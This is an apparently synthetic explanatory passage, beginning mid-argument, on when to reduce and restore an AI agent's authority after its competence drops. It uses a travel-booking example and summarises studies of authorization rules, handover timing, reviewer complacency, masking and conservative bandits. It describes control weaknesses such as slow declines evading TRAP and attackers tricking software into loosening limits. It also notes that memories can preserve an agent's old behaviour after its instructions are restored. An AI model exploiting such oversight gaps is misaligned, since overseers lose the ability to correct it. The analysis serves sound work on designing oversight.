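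The gap reduces value only slightly near the break-even point. At a competence of 0.87, acting alone is worth only 0.15 less per booking than asking. But the gap delays both reducing authority and restoring it. After the overnight switch, the estimate takes 13 bookings instead of 8 to trigger a contraction, and the climb from 0.60 to 0.93 takes about 142 proposals instead of 96.

Hysteresis also means that two agents with the same estimated competence can have different authority when one's estimate has been falling and the other's has been rising. So a new manager can't tell from an agent's permissions how competent it currently is.

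### An automatic rule in simulation

How such a rule behaves depends on whether the agent declines suddenly or gradually. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated one called the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP. At each interval it combines three signals, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

g = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk.

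The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, but the agent's actual level changes by these rules:

1. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single interval, authority falls immediately to the level that matches the new score, if that is lower.
2. If the score stays at least 0.05 above the top of the current level for three intervals in a row, authority rises by one level.
3. Otherwise authority stays the same.

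The researchers generated 100 sequences of signals, each 100 intervals long. Trust and stability dropped and risk rose at interval 40, and conditions began to improve at interval 60. They applied TRAP and four alternatives to the same sequences. One alternative never changed the agent's authority. Another, the symmetric rule, raised or lowered it only after three intervals in a row. The other two applied TRAP's rule to trust alone or to risk alone.

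| Rule | Intervals until first reduction | Intervals from start of recovery to first increase | Increases during recovery with trust below 0.60, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0 | 10.7 | 55.5 |
| Symmetric | 2.0 | 17.1 | 48.0 |
| Trust alone | 0 | 15.1 | 50.5 |
| Risk alone | 0 | 2.3 | 79.5 |

TRAP reduced authority immediately and then began to restore it 37.5% sooner than the symmetric rule, but that figure covers only the first step up. The advantage came from about a third of the sequences, and the two rules took the same time in the rest. The symmetric rule was probably slower because it had often not reduced authority as far, so its next level up was higher and took longer to reach.

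Returning an agent to its original level would take much longer. With the simulator's average settings, readiness rises by about 0.007 per interval during recovery, so an average agent would reach the required score only as the simulation ends.

The risk-only rule restored authority fastest, but it made about 24% of its increases during the decline. Its signal fluctuated from one interval to the next, and some of the jumps looked like recovery.

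Requiring more evidence lengthened TRAP's recovery. Raising the margin above the current level from 0.03 to 0.07 increased the average time to the first step up from 9.2 to 12.6 intervals. Raising the number of consecutive intervals from two to four increased that time from 9.5 to 11.7 intervals. Changing the size of the drop that triggers a reduction did not affect recovery.

TRAP failed when Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over several intervals. It can lower authority only after a sharp drop, so if readiness declines slowly enough, the agent keeps its authority however low its readiness gets. The table gives the average number of intervals, out of the 20 between decline and recovery, in which the agent held more authority than its score supported.

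| Length of decline | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The travel firm could have the same problem if its new policy spread through five departments one at a time. Each department's switch would lower the agent's overall competence by 0.07, too little to trigger a limit of 0.10 per step. After all five switches, the agent's competence would be 0.60, but it would still have all its authority. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a fallback that reduces authority whenever the score itself is too low, but they haven't tested it.

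The results show how a rule's arithmetic works more than how real agents behave. The signals are synthetic, drawn from one random stream with one kind of decline, and the six levels grant no actual permissions. The measure of excess authority also relies on the readiness score, so it can't show whether that score is any good. In the travel example, a trust signal built from old approvals would stay high after the switch, and TRAP would not detect the problem.

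### Taking over and handing back after clustered incidents

A rule can also account for the way one mistake may lead to others. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, then misread the confusing result. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models the best times for a person to take over from such an agent and to hand control back.

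They describe the rate of incidents with a *Hawkes process*, in which each incident temporarily raises the chance of more. In simplified form, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ),

where μ is the background rate, the tᵢ are the times of earlier incidents, and φ shrinks as an incident recedes into the past. To check that history matters, Yan and colleagues analysed two archives of agents' work. In both, a model that included earlier incidents predicted later ones better than a model that didn't. They call this analysis exploratory, and in one archive the test data contained only 52 incidents.

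The control problem has two modes. In one, a person directs the work with AI help and decides how much effort to put into checking. In the other, the AI works alone and its policy never changes. The controller sets a switching rate ν but can't choose the exact moment of a switch, so the average wait is 1/ν. Its objective rewards progress and final quality, and subtracts penalties for labour, checking, instability and each handover.

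Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller in a simulated project. Their method, Hawkes-PPO, keeps several running counts for each type of incident. Each incident adds one to every count of its type, and the counts then decay at different rates. The table compares Hawkes-PPO with other controllers, including a benchmark that had access to the true incident rates. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

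| Controller | Starting with the AI | Starting with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Hawkes-PPO | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Same learning method without fading memories | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | n/a |
| Person always in control | n/a | −96.0 |

Switching control between the person and the agent did better than leaving either permanently in charge, and information about when past incidents happened made a clear difference. Without it, when the person started in control, the learned controller did worse than leaving them in charge. However, a record of past incidents that faded over time didn't help two other learning methods, so the benefit may depend on the training method as well as the information.

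The best amount of human control varied widely with the assumptions. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time if incidents triggered others at half the baseline strength, 46.4% at the baseline and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline cut the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A firm that is unsure how strongly its agent's incidents trigger others can't use this model to choose a sensible handback time.

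With a higher fee for each handover, control switched less often, and the side that started in control kept it for longer. Separate thresholds have the same effect, but here it results from the fee instead of from a gap that someone chose. This gives the firm a reason to set a wider gap when handovers are more disruptive.

In one simulated run that Yan and colleagues describe, checking fell and the tendency to hand control back rose as time passed without incidents. This makes sense in their model because the danger fades by itself. It would be a mistake after a change of preferences, because an agent's outdated booking rule is still wrong after a month without incidents in which managers did all the booking. The agent has to show that it has learned the new preference. The model also assumes that the controller sees incidents immediately, and Yan and colleagues note that detection delays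 could make longer supervision worthwhile.

### Who may restore authority

TRAP restores authority automatically, but several proposals require a person's permission. In *gated exploration*, proposed by Basich and colleagues, a robot that expects a higher level of autonomy to save effort must first ask a person to add that level to the ones it may use. It considers only levels next to its current one.

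The proof that the robot eventually reaches its best level of autonomy requires the person to be willing to allow every step on the way. If the travel manager would never supervise bookings as they happened, an agent could be stuck asking first, even though she would have been happy to let it book alone. Earning permission can also take a lot of experience. When the delivery robot's tasks varied at random across the campus, it needed about 375 pieces of feedback to get close to its best level everywhere.

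In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) give an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill, and software compares how often people correct it in successive batches of work. The agent moves up a level only if its correction rate is below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier, and a person records their authorisation. If an automatic quality score is available, enough of the outputs must also pass it. The agent automatically loses the level when its correction rate or uncertainty gets too high. To regain it, the agent must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. Basing demotion on a rate instead of a single error keeps ordinary mistakes from moving the agent up and down.

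Requiring improvement could block an agent that is already good. An agent can easily meet the requirement just after relearning, when the earlier batch is full of stale bookings. But with batches of 20 proposals, an agent steady at 0.95 would have a lower correction rate than three batches earlier only about a third of the time. If that earlier batch had no corrections, the agent couldn't improve on it at all. The firm would do better to drop this condition and rely on the limit. Weber and Taneja's small pilot measured the quality of written answers and didn't test the rules for promotion and demotion.

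In *Making Agents More Consistent*, by the same two researchers, a person likewise authorises each promotion after seeing a readable summary of what would change. Before that, the new version of a routine runs alongside the old one without affecting anything, so people can compare the results. The travel firm could do the same by hiding its agent's ticket choices from managers until they have made their own. This takes more of their time than approving proposals, but it prevents them from accepting a ticket just because the agent proposed it.

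The main argument for letting software reduce authority but not restore it is that wrongly restricting an agent is easier to notice and undo than wrongly trusting it. A competent agent that keeps asking costs the firm 0.25 per booking, but the manager who answers its questions can see that they are unnecessary. If the firm restores authority to an agent at 0.60, it loses 1.5 per booking and may not notice, because it has just stopped checking. Some of those bookings will also be non-refundable.

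In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose RiskGate, a system whose automatic controller may tighten its limits or stop the agent but may never loosen the limits. If software could loosen a limit, an attacker might trick it into doing so. Suppose a measure of unusual behaviour stands at 0.08 and the limit is 0.10, which leaves a safety margin of 20%. Raising the limit to 0.16 increases the apparent margin to 50%, although the agent's behaviour has not changed.

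The drawback is that false alarms accumulate. If the travel firm's detector raises one false alarm per 1,000 bookings, each one leaves the agent restricted until an operator steps in. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that excessive restriction is a problem, and they haven't yet tested the system quantitatively. They also point out that attackers can steal the credentials operators use to override a system, so requiring a person to step in doesn't remove the security risk.

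Shajari proposes a middle course between human permission and full automation, in which the principal sets a ceiling in advance and software may reduce or restore authority below it according to current evidence. Whenever authority changes, the system increases a version number called an *epoch*. If the travel agent had queued a purchase under epoch 41 and a reduction in authority began epoch 42, the payment system would reject the purchase until a person or software authorised it again. Restoring authority begins another epoch, so it doesn't make old purchases valid again. Shajari tested these mechanisms on a simulated trading system. They worked as designed there, but the tests don't show that they prevent harm.

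| Proposal | Who may reduce authority | Who may restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Shihab and colleagues | Software | Software |
| Shajari | Software | Software, up to the principal's ceiling |
| Weber and Taneja | Software | A person, once the agent passes the tests |
| Marín and Chaudhary | Software | An operator only |

Requiring a person to approve each restoration takes attention, and the approvals may become routine. If the firm treats four kinds of action separately in five departments, a single regime change could lead to 20 requests to restore authority, and a tired manager may approve them all without reading them.

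Careless reviewing also makes the evidence for restoring authority less reliable. Suppose a manager notices only half of the wrong tickets that the agent proposes. An agent with a competence of 0.80 then appears to have one of 0.90, and it completes a run of 20 approvals in 72 proposals on average instead of 429. If she approves everything, any agent completes the run in 20. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may reflect a complacent reviewer, and they recommend planting occasional test cases. If the firm planted five wrong tickets, a manager who notices only half would have about a 3% chance of catching all five.

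*Making Agents More Consistent* proposes monitoring reviewers directly, with software that records how long they take, how often they reject requests and whether they open the evidence. If reviewers approve requests within seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for a quarter, the system would stop accepting new routines without individual review. But a reviewer might reject nothing because the agent is very good, so a lack of rejections is weak evidence of careless reviewing unless some requests contain planted errors.

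Mistaken fare holds cost little, so software could automatically restore the agent's permission to hold fares, under a ceiling that the travel manager set in advance. This saves managers' attention for the decisions that need it. Wrong tickets and non-refundable packages cost far more, so a person should authorise restoring the agent's permission to buy either. That person should see the agent's recent choices on trips where the old and new preferences conflict, and should be able to restore supervised booking first.

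## Weighing caution against recovery time

Requiring a long approval run prevents agents that have not relearned from regaining full authority, but it also makes competent agents keep asking for approval. To choose a run length, the travel firm has to measure both drawbacks in the same units. It can do this by following one overnight switch from the first wrong booking until the agent regains full authority.

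### One switch from start to finish

Suppose someone checks every booking, so the cumulative-sum test detects the switch after about 12. The firm then makes the agent ask about every trip, and the agent's competence recovers with the number of decisions it observes, n:

p(n) = 0.95 − 0.35 × exp(−n/20).

This curve is an assumption. It starts at 0.60, rises quickly while there is a lot to correct, and levels off at the old 0.95. Competence reaches the break-even point of 0.90 when exp(−n/20) = 1/7, or n = 20 × ln 7, which is about 39 decisions. Managers then start counting consecutive approvals.

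| Run required | Detection | Relearning | Approval run | Decisions until authority returns | Lost on needless questions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 39 | 13 | 64 | 3 | 22 |
| 20 | 12 | 39 | 36 | 87 | 9 | 28 |
| 30 | 12 | 39 | 73 | 124 | 18 | 37 |

The losses are relative to a firm that always knows whether acting alone or asking is better. Each booking the agent makes alone before the change is detected loses 1.5 compared with asking, for a total of about 19 over the unrounded delay of 12.4 bookings. The 39 questions during relearning lose nothing, because asking is better throughout that period. Each needless question after full recovery loses 0.25.

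The dozen unnoticed bookings therefore lose about as much as the 73 proposals in the longest run. Halving the detection delay would save the firm about 9, the same as cutting the required run from 30 to 20, without restoring autonomy to any agent that isn't ready.

The table treats the stages as sequential. If managers started counting approvals from the agent's first proposal, relearning and the approval run would overlap and authority would return sooner. The table also assumes a competence of 0.95 throughout the run, but competence is only 0.90 when the count starts, so the run takes somewhat longer than the table shows. The first questions in the run lose almost nothing, because asking and acting alone are worth the same at 0.90. For the run of 10, the true loss on needless questions is closer to 1 than to 3.

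### Restoring authority too early

Suppose relearning stalls at 0.80, perhaps because the agent has learned that managers want cheap tickets but not that they refuse flights before 6 a.m. Acting alone then loses 0.5 per booking compared with asking, and the problem takes about 49 bookings to detect. Restoring autonomy too early therefore loses about 25 each time, as much as 100 unnecessary questions.

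An agent can also regain and lose its authority repeatedly. An agent stuck at 0.80 completes a run of 10 after 42 proposals on average, books 49 trips alone, then loses its authority and starts again. Over 1,000 bookings, it would lose the firm about 270. Requiring a run of 20 would reduce that loss to about 50, and requiring a run of 30 would reduce it to about 6.

The best run length depends on how often agents stall. Over 1,000 bookings with no further change, a run of 10 is cheapest if the chance of stalling is below about 2.5%, a run of 20 if it is between there and about 17%, and a run of 30 if it is higher. A firm that doesn't know how often its agents stall could reasonably start with 20.

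The figure of 49 bookings holds only if someone still checks every booking after the agent regains its authority, which defeats much of the purpose of restoring it. If a reviewer checks one in five and the alarm threshold stays the same, detection takes about 247 bookings and a premature return loses about 124. A run of 30 then has the lowest expected loss once the chance of stalling exceeds about 6%.

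These calculations don't account for how people react. In a user study reported in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a participant remarked that after one wrong action, an agent needs a long period of good behaviour to regain trust. Restoring autonomy too early may therefore make the next restoration slower. But waiting longer means more approval requests, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns can make reviewers less careful.

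### Waiting under supervision

The firm can lose less over a long run by letting the agent complete most of it under supervision. When a manager reviews each ticket while it is still refundable, a competent agent's booking is worth only 0.03 less than if the agent acted alone.

Suppose the agent moves to supervised booking after 10 approvals in a row, and to full authority after 30 supervised bookings in a row without a correction. The manager catches 80% of wrong tickets, so a competent agent appears right 96% of the time and needs about 60 bookings to complete the second run. Full authority returns after about 125 decisions, almost the same as with a single run of 30. But the total loss is 24 instead of 37, because the agent spends most of the wait doing nearly full-value work.

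Supervision also limits the harm if an unready agent gets through the first run. At 0.80, supervised booking is worth 0.17 less than asking, while acting alone is worth 0.5 less. The number of decisions until full authority returns is therefore a poor measure of the value lost through caution.

### When a mistake costs 40

For a non-refundable package that costs the firm 40 if it is wrong, acting alone at a competence of 0.95 is worth

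0.95 − 0.05 × 40 = −1.05,

which is 1.55 less than asking. A fully recovered agent buying these packages alone would lose slightly more per decision than the stale agent loses on ordinary tickets. Full authority should therefore not return at 0.95, however many approvals the agent collects. The threshold formula requires 0.988. To show that an agent exceeds this level, with the same 5% risk of error as before, the firm would need about 245 proposals without a mistake.

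An agent at 0.95 should act alone only if a mistake loses less than 9. As the loss from a mistake approaches 9, asking needlessly loses less and acting alone too soon loses more. If a mistake loses 8, an agent at 0.95 loses only 0.05 by asking a needless question, while an agent at 0.80 loses 1.3 on each decision it makes alone. The second loss is then 26 times the first, up from 2 times.

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running company agents, assigns trust separately for each skill. A sales agent may qualify leads without supervision but only draft contract negotiations. Legal commitments and large refunds need approval regardless of the agent's record on other tasks. The travel agent never had authority to buy expensive packages alone, so it has fully recovered on this task once its competence returns. A firm that measured recovery by how many actions the agent took alone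 would be tempted to give it authority it should never have.

### Repeated changes

Now suppose the firm changes its mind every 200 decisions, and each change sets the agent back to 0.60.

| Run required | Time the agent is autonomous after recovery | Average worth per booking | Shortest interval at which autonomy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 0.58 | 139 decisions |
| 20 | 56% | 0.55 | 162 decisions |
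| 30 | 38% | 0.50 | 199 decisions |

If the agent always asked about every trip, each booking would be worth 0.50, so with a run of 30 the firm gains almost nothing by ever letting it book alone. The firm loses about 19 after each change before anyone notices it. Each autonomous booking after recovery earns back 0.25, so the agent needs about 75 of them to make up that loss. If changes come at shorter intervals than those in the last column, the firm should have the agent ask about every trip permanently.

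A shorter run looks better in the table because the table includes no stalled agents. Speeding up relearning is a safer way to improve the figures than shortening the run. If the firm alternates between two known preferences, such as speed in the conference season and low cost for the rest of the year, the agent can load a saved, dated copy of the right rules instead of spending 39 decisions relearning them. With a run of 20, it would then be autonomous 76% of the time.

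Learning theory also suggests that losses mount with each change. *Stress-Aware Learning under KL Drift via Trust-Decayed Mirror Descent* (2025) considers a common family of algorithms that choose between two experts by shifting weight towards whichever has done better. Without a signal that conditions have changed, such an algorithm can lose at least a constant amount at every change, so its total loss can grow in proportion to the number of changes. A warning immediately after each change shortens the time it spends relying on the wrong expert. A travel manager can provide that warning by sending the agent one message about each new policy.

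### Building trust from fewer observations

The calculations so far assume that every decision provides evidence. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, models what happens when evidence arrives more slowly. The model, which he calls the Return Operator, tracks trust σ, the support that an agent's record gives to its competence:

dσ/dt = η(s − σ) − δ(σ − σ₀).

Here, s is the agent's true skill, η is the rate at which people observe its results, and δ is the rate at which old evidence stops counting. The first term moves trust towards true skill. The second moves it towards σ₀, the level the firm assumes without evidence.

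Trust stops changing when the two terms balance, at

σ* = (ηs + δσ₀) / (η + δ).

The gap between trust and this final level shrinks in proportion to exp(−(η + δ)t). The time constant, 1/(η + δ), is the time it takes to close about 63% of the gap. With a prior σ₀ of zero, the final level is ηs/(η + δ). The table shows the effect of observing an agent less often when its skill is 0.95 and δ is 0.01.

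| Observation rate η | Time constant | Final trust, prior of 0 | Final trust, prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.02 | 33 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Observing the agent at the lower rate more than triples the time constant and reduces the maximum level trust can reach. With a prior of zero, trust can reach 0.90 only if the observation rate is at least 18 times the decay rate. Neither observation rate is that high, so a firm that used this score with a 0.90 threshold would keep a competent agent asking for permission indefinitely.

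This happens partly because the score treats missing evidence as evidence of incompetence. The discounted average used earlier gives old results less weight but doesn't add imaginary failures, so it levels off at the true 0.95. A firm should probably prefer that kind of score and report separately how much evidence it rests on. Even then, reducing the agent's authority by giving it fewer trips slows the return of trust, whereas an agent that proposes a ticket for every trip provides as much evidence as before.

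### Counting results before correction

Azevedo also distinguishes an agent's raw success rate from the success rate after someone has corrected its work. If a reviewer catches a share c of the errors, the corrected rate is

σ + (1 − σ)c.

Suppose the travel agent's competence is still 0.60 and managers catch 80% of its wrong tickets. Travellers then receive an acceptable ticket 92% of the time. If the firm measured only the delivered tickets, the stale agent would appear to have passed 0.90, and the firm would restore its authority because of the managers' corrections. Azevedo calls this *masking*. To avoid it, the firm has to record each of the agent's proposals before anyone changes it.

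The same model gives the share of work that someone must review to maintain a target level of quality:

(target − σ) / ((1 − σ)c).

To deliver acceptable tickets 90% of the time, managers would have to review 94% of bookings when the agent's competence is 0.60 and 63% when it reaches 0.80. The firm could therefore relax its checks gradually as the agent relearns. However, each reduction in checks lowers η, so the firm would learn about further improvement more slowly.

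Azevedo tested the equations in simulations with 80 to 144 task types, repeated with 20 to 30 random seeds. A policy that tracked only corrected results granted 36% too much authority. He also modelled a software workflow with 2,400 items, where the reviewer stage's success rate rose from 0.62 before correction to 0.90 after it.

The model also estimates how long a system can run before someone needs to intervene, by dividing its margin above the required quality by the rate at which quality declines. In the software workflow, a margin of 0.064 and a decline of 0.012 per unit of time gave about 5.3 units. In the controlled simulations, this time varied with the rate of decline almost exactly as predicted, but the formula overestimated it by about 20%. If the travel agent's competence fell by 0.001 per booking, its margin of 0.05 would last 50 bookings. An overnight switch uses up the whole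 margin at once, so a review schedule based on gradual decline doesn't protect against it.

The agreement between theory and simulation only weakly supports the model, because the simulator uses the same assumptions as the equations. Azevedo acknowledges this, along with the lack of strong competing methods and of agents that adapt to their reviewers. But the distinction between raw and corrected results follows from the definitions, so it doesn't depend on the simulations.

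### The cost of checking forever

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured the losses from continued checking when one AI agent supervises another. Four agents play a survival game in which each knows one part of a password. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part, or volunteer a complete password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates a random agent.

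Three of the agents ran on the model under test, while Chen scripted the fourth to be reliable or to fail at set times. She compared how often each model checked its teammates with and without memory of earlier games. The table gives checks per game, along with survival across all conditions in which the scripted agent failed.

| Model | No memory | Reliable teammate | One early failure | Survival, % |
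|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 43.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash survived the least even though it checked the most, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. The game exaggerates this effect because hesitation can be fatal, whereas a needless question loses the travel firm only 0.25. Flash is also a smaller model that may have played badly for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that checking as much as possible isn't always safe. A travel agent could also do harm by waiting for approval while the last seats sold out.

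Trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and the timing of failures mattered more than their number. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at the teammate that had failed. When two failures were spread over several games, the share was 24%, about the same as after a single failure.

An overnight change of preferences produces this kind of cluster of failures because many of the agent's rules become wrong at once. A supervising model that reacted like Sonnet might keep checking long after the travel agent had learned the new preferences. The evidence is thin, since the experiment had 10 runs for each pattern of failures, used simple arithmetic puzzles, and involved a teammate that never had to relearn anything. But it is a reason to restore autonomy based on a fresh record of the agent's proposals rather than a supervising model's impression of the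 agent.

### Whether the path matters

Under some restoration rules, including the one Shihab and colleagues tested, an agent's authority depends on its history as well as its current condition. Ziegler (2026) asked in *When Regulation Has Memory* whether the amount of control an agent needs also depends on its history.

Her simulated agent has an internal state with a measurable level of uncertainty. A controller adjusts its *gain*, the strength of its corrections, to keep that uncertainty near a target. Ziegler raised the target steadily from 0.15 to 0.45 and then lowered it to 0.15 without resetting the agent. At the same target, the controller used less gain on the way down than on the way up. This pattern appeared in eight of the nine combinations of disturbance and starting gain she tried, with 30 matched pairs of runs for each.

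Each pair compared a controller that stabilised the agent before a disturbance with one that reacted afterwards. Acting first needed less gain on average in all nine combinations. The advantage was least consistent when the controller started weakest and the disturbance was strongest, where acting first needed less gain in only 63% of pairs.

These results have little direct bearing on changes in preference. The simulation has no task or principal, and its target is the agent's own uncertainty rather than anything a person wants. The simulated agent also needed less control on the return path, while an agent recovering from a regime change typically needs more oversight than it did before. Part of the effect may be lag, since a slow controller trails any moving target. Ziegler didn't vary the speed of the change or hold the target still to see whether the gap would close. The simulation does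 support the narrower point that current conditions alone may not determine how much control an agent needs.

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) offers evidence closer to the travel firm's problem. Tallam gave an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini a written description of itself as careful and aware of uncertainty, then replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers. The agent also built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories.

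Another model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive style on five tasks, such as deciding whether to release a security patch. The rating was 2.0 under the original description, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the original description returned. The share of the shift that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Changing an agent's instructions may therefore leave much of its behaviour in place if its memory still supports the old behaviour. For the travel firm, a new instruction to keep costs low might do little while the agent's memory still holds hundreds of approved direct flights. Tallam calls the experiment a narrow proof of concept. The figure also doesn't show that the remaining behaviour was wrong, because the memories recorded what users had apparently wanted. The agent was described as cautious but its users preferred speed, and someone would have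 to decide which should take priority.

### A price for staying close to a safe default

Instead of choosing an approval run, the firm could set a limit on its losses while the agent relearns. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) works out how much performance must be given up to guarantee such a limit. Its example is a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point.

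The learner has a default option worth μ₀ per decision and K alternatives of unknown worth. After every decision t, the expected value of everything it has chosen so far must be at least

(1 − α) × μ₀ × t,

where α is the fraction it may lose. Any surplus above this floor is its *budget*. Choosing the default adds αμ₀ to the budget, while choosing an option worth less than (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

Conservative UCB, the algorithm Wu and colleagues propose, finds the option with the highest plausible value. It then calculates the lowest plausible budget that would remain after choosing that option. It tries the option if that budget is zero or more, and otherwise takes the default.

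Suppose the travel firm's default is to ask, which is worth 0.5, and α is 0.1. The floor is then 0.45 per booking, and each question adds 0.05 to the budget. If the agent books alone at a competence of 0.60, it uses 1.45 of the budget, so it must ask 29 questions to make up for one such booking. At 0.80, it must ask nine. At 0.89 or above, booking alone doesn't reduce the budget. Wu and colleagues' guarantees assume payoffs between 0 and 1, so the firm would have to rescale its values before relying on them, but the budget works the same way.

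The guarantee has a price in regret, measured here against the single best option. Over n decisions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret of Conservative UCB grows in proportion to

√(nK) + K/(αμ₀).

The first term is the regret of an unrestricted learner, and the second is the regret added by caution. Wu and colleagues compare Conservative UCB with BudgetFirst, which takes the default until it has built up enough reward to cover every loss it might make later, then learns without restriction. Its regret grows in proportion to √(nK)/(αμ₀), so caution multiplies the regret instead of adding to it. With 10,000 decisions, four alternatives, a default worth 0.5 and α of 0.1, and ignoring constants, the regret is 200 for the unrestricted learner, 280 for Conservative UCB and 4,000 for BudgetFirst.

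BudgetFirst resembles a firm that makes its agent ask questions throughout a long fixed period and then gives it complete freedom. The comparison suggests that mixing occasional trials with questions from the start loses much less reward. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of about K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if it only has to be above the floor at the end.

In the simulations, the default was worth 0.5, one alternative 0.6 and three others 0.4. Conservative UCB did worse than an unrestricted learner when α was close to zero, but with α at 0.1 it eventually did nearly as well. Not knowing the default's value in advance made relatively little difference.

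The main results assume that the value of each option never changes. Wu and colleagues also consider alternatives whose payoffs can change arbitrarily, which is closer to a regime change. The loss from caution in their guarantee then grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀), or 400 instead of 20 in the example, and they don't know whether a better method could reduce it. They still assume that the default's value stays fixed. "Book the usual direct flight" would fail this condition after the switch to low cost. "Ask a manager" would meet it only if managers had kept up their skills, and otherwise the firm would have no safe default.

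*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a further difficulty. In tasks where one action affects the next, returning to the default policy may not rebuild the budget immediately. For example, if the agent has already cancelled a traveller's ticket, asking a manager doesn't undo the cancellation.

With a running total, a long good record also lets the agent make more bad bookings before the limit stops it. While the travel agent books alone at 0.95, each booking adds 0.30 to its budget. After 1,000 such bookings it has built up 300, and since each stale booking uses 1.45, it could make about 207 of them after the switch before reaching the limit. Checking the total less often would make this worse, although *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) shows that less frequent checks reduce the regret that caution adds.

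The firm could reset the budget to zero whenever it detects a change, but any delay in detection would delay the reset. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) applies the limit to every decision separately, so the learner can't use past successes to offset later losses. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same kind of limit. For the travel firm, each booking would have to be worth at least 0.45 on average, so the agent could act alone only at a competence of 0.89 or more. The agent would have to estimate its competence from evidence gathered since the switch, because its old record would still give an estimate of 0.95.
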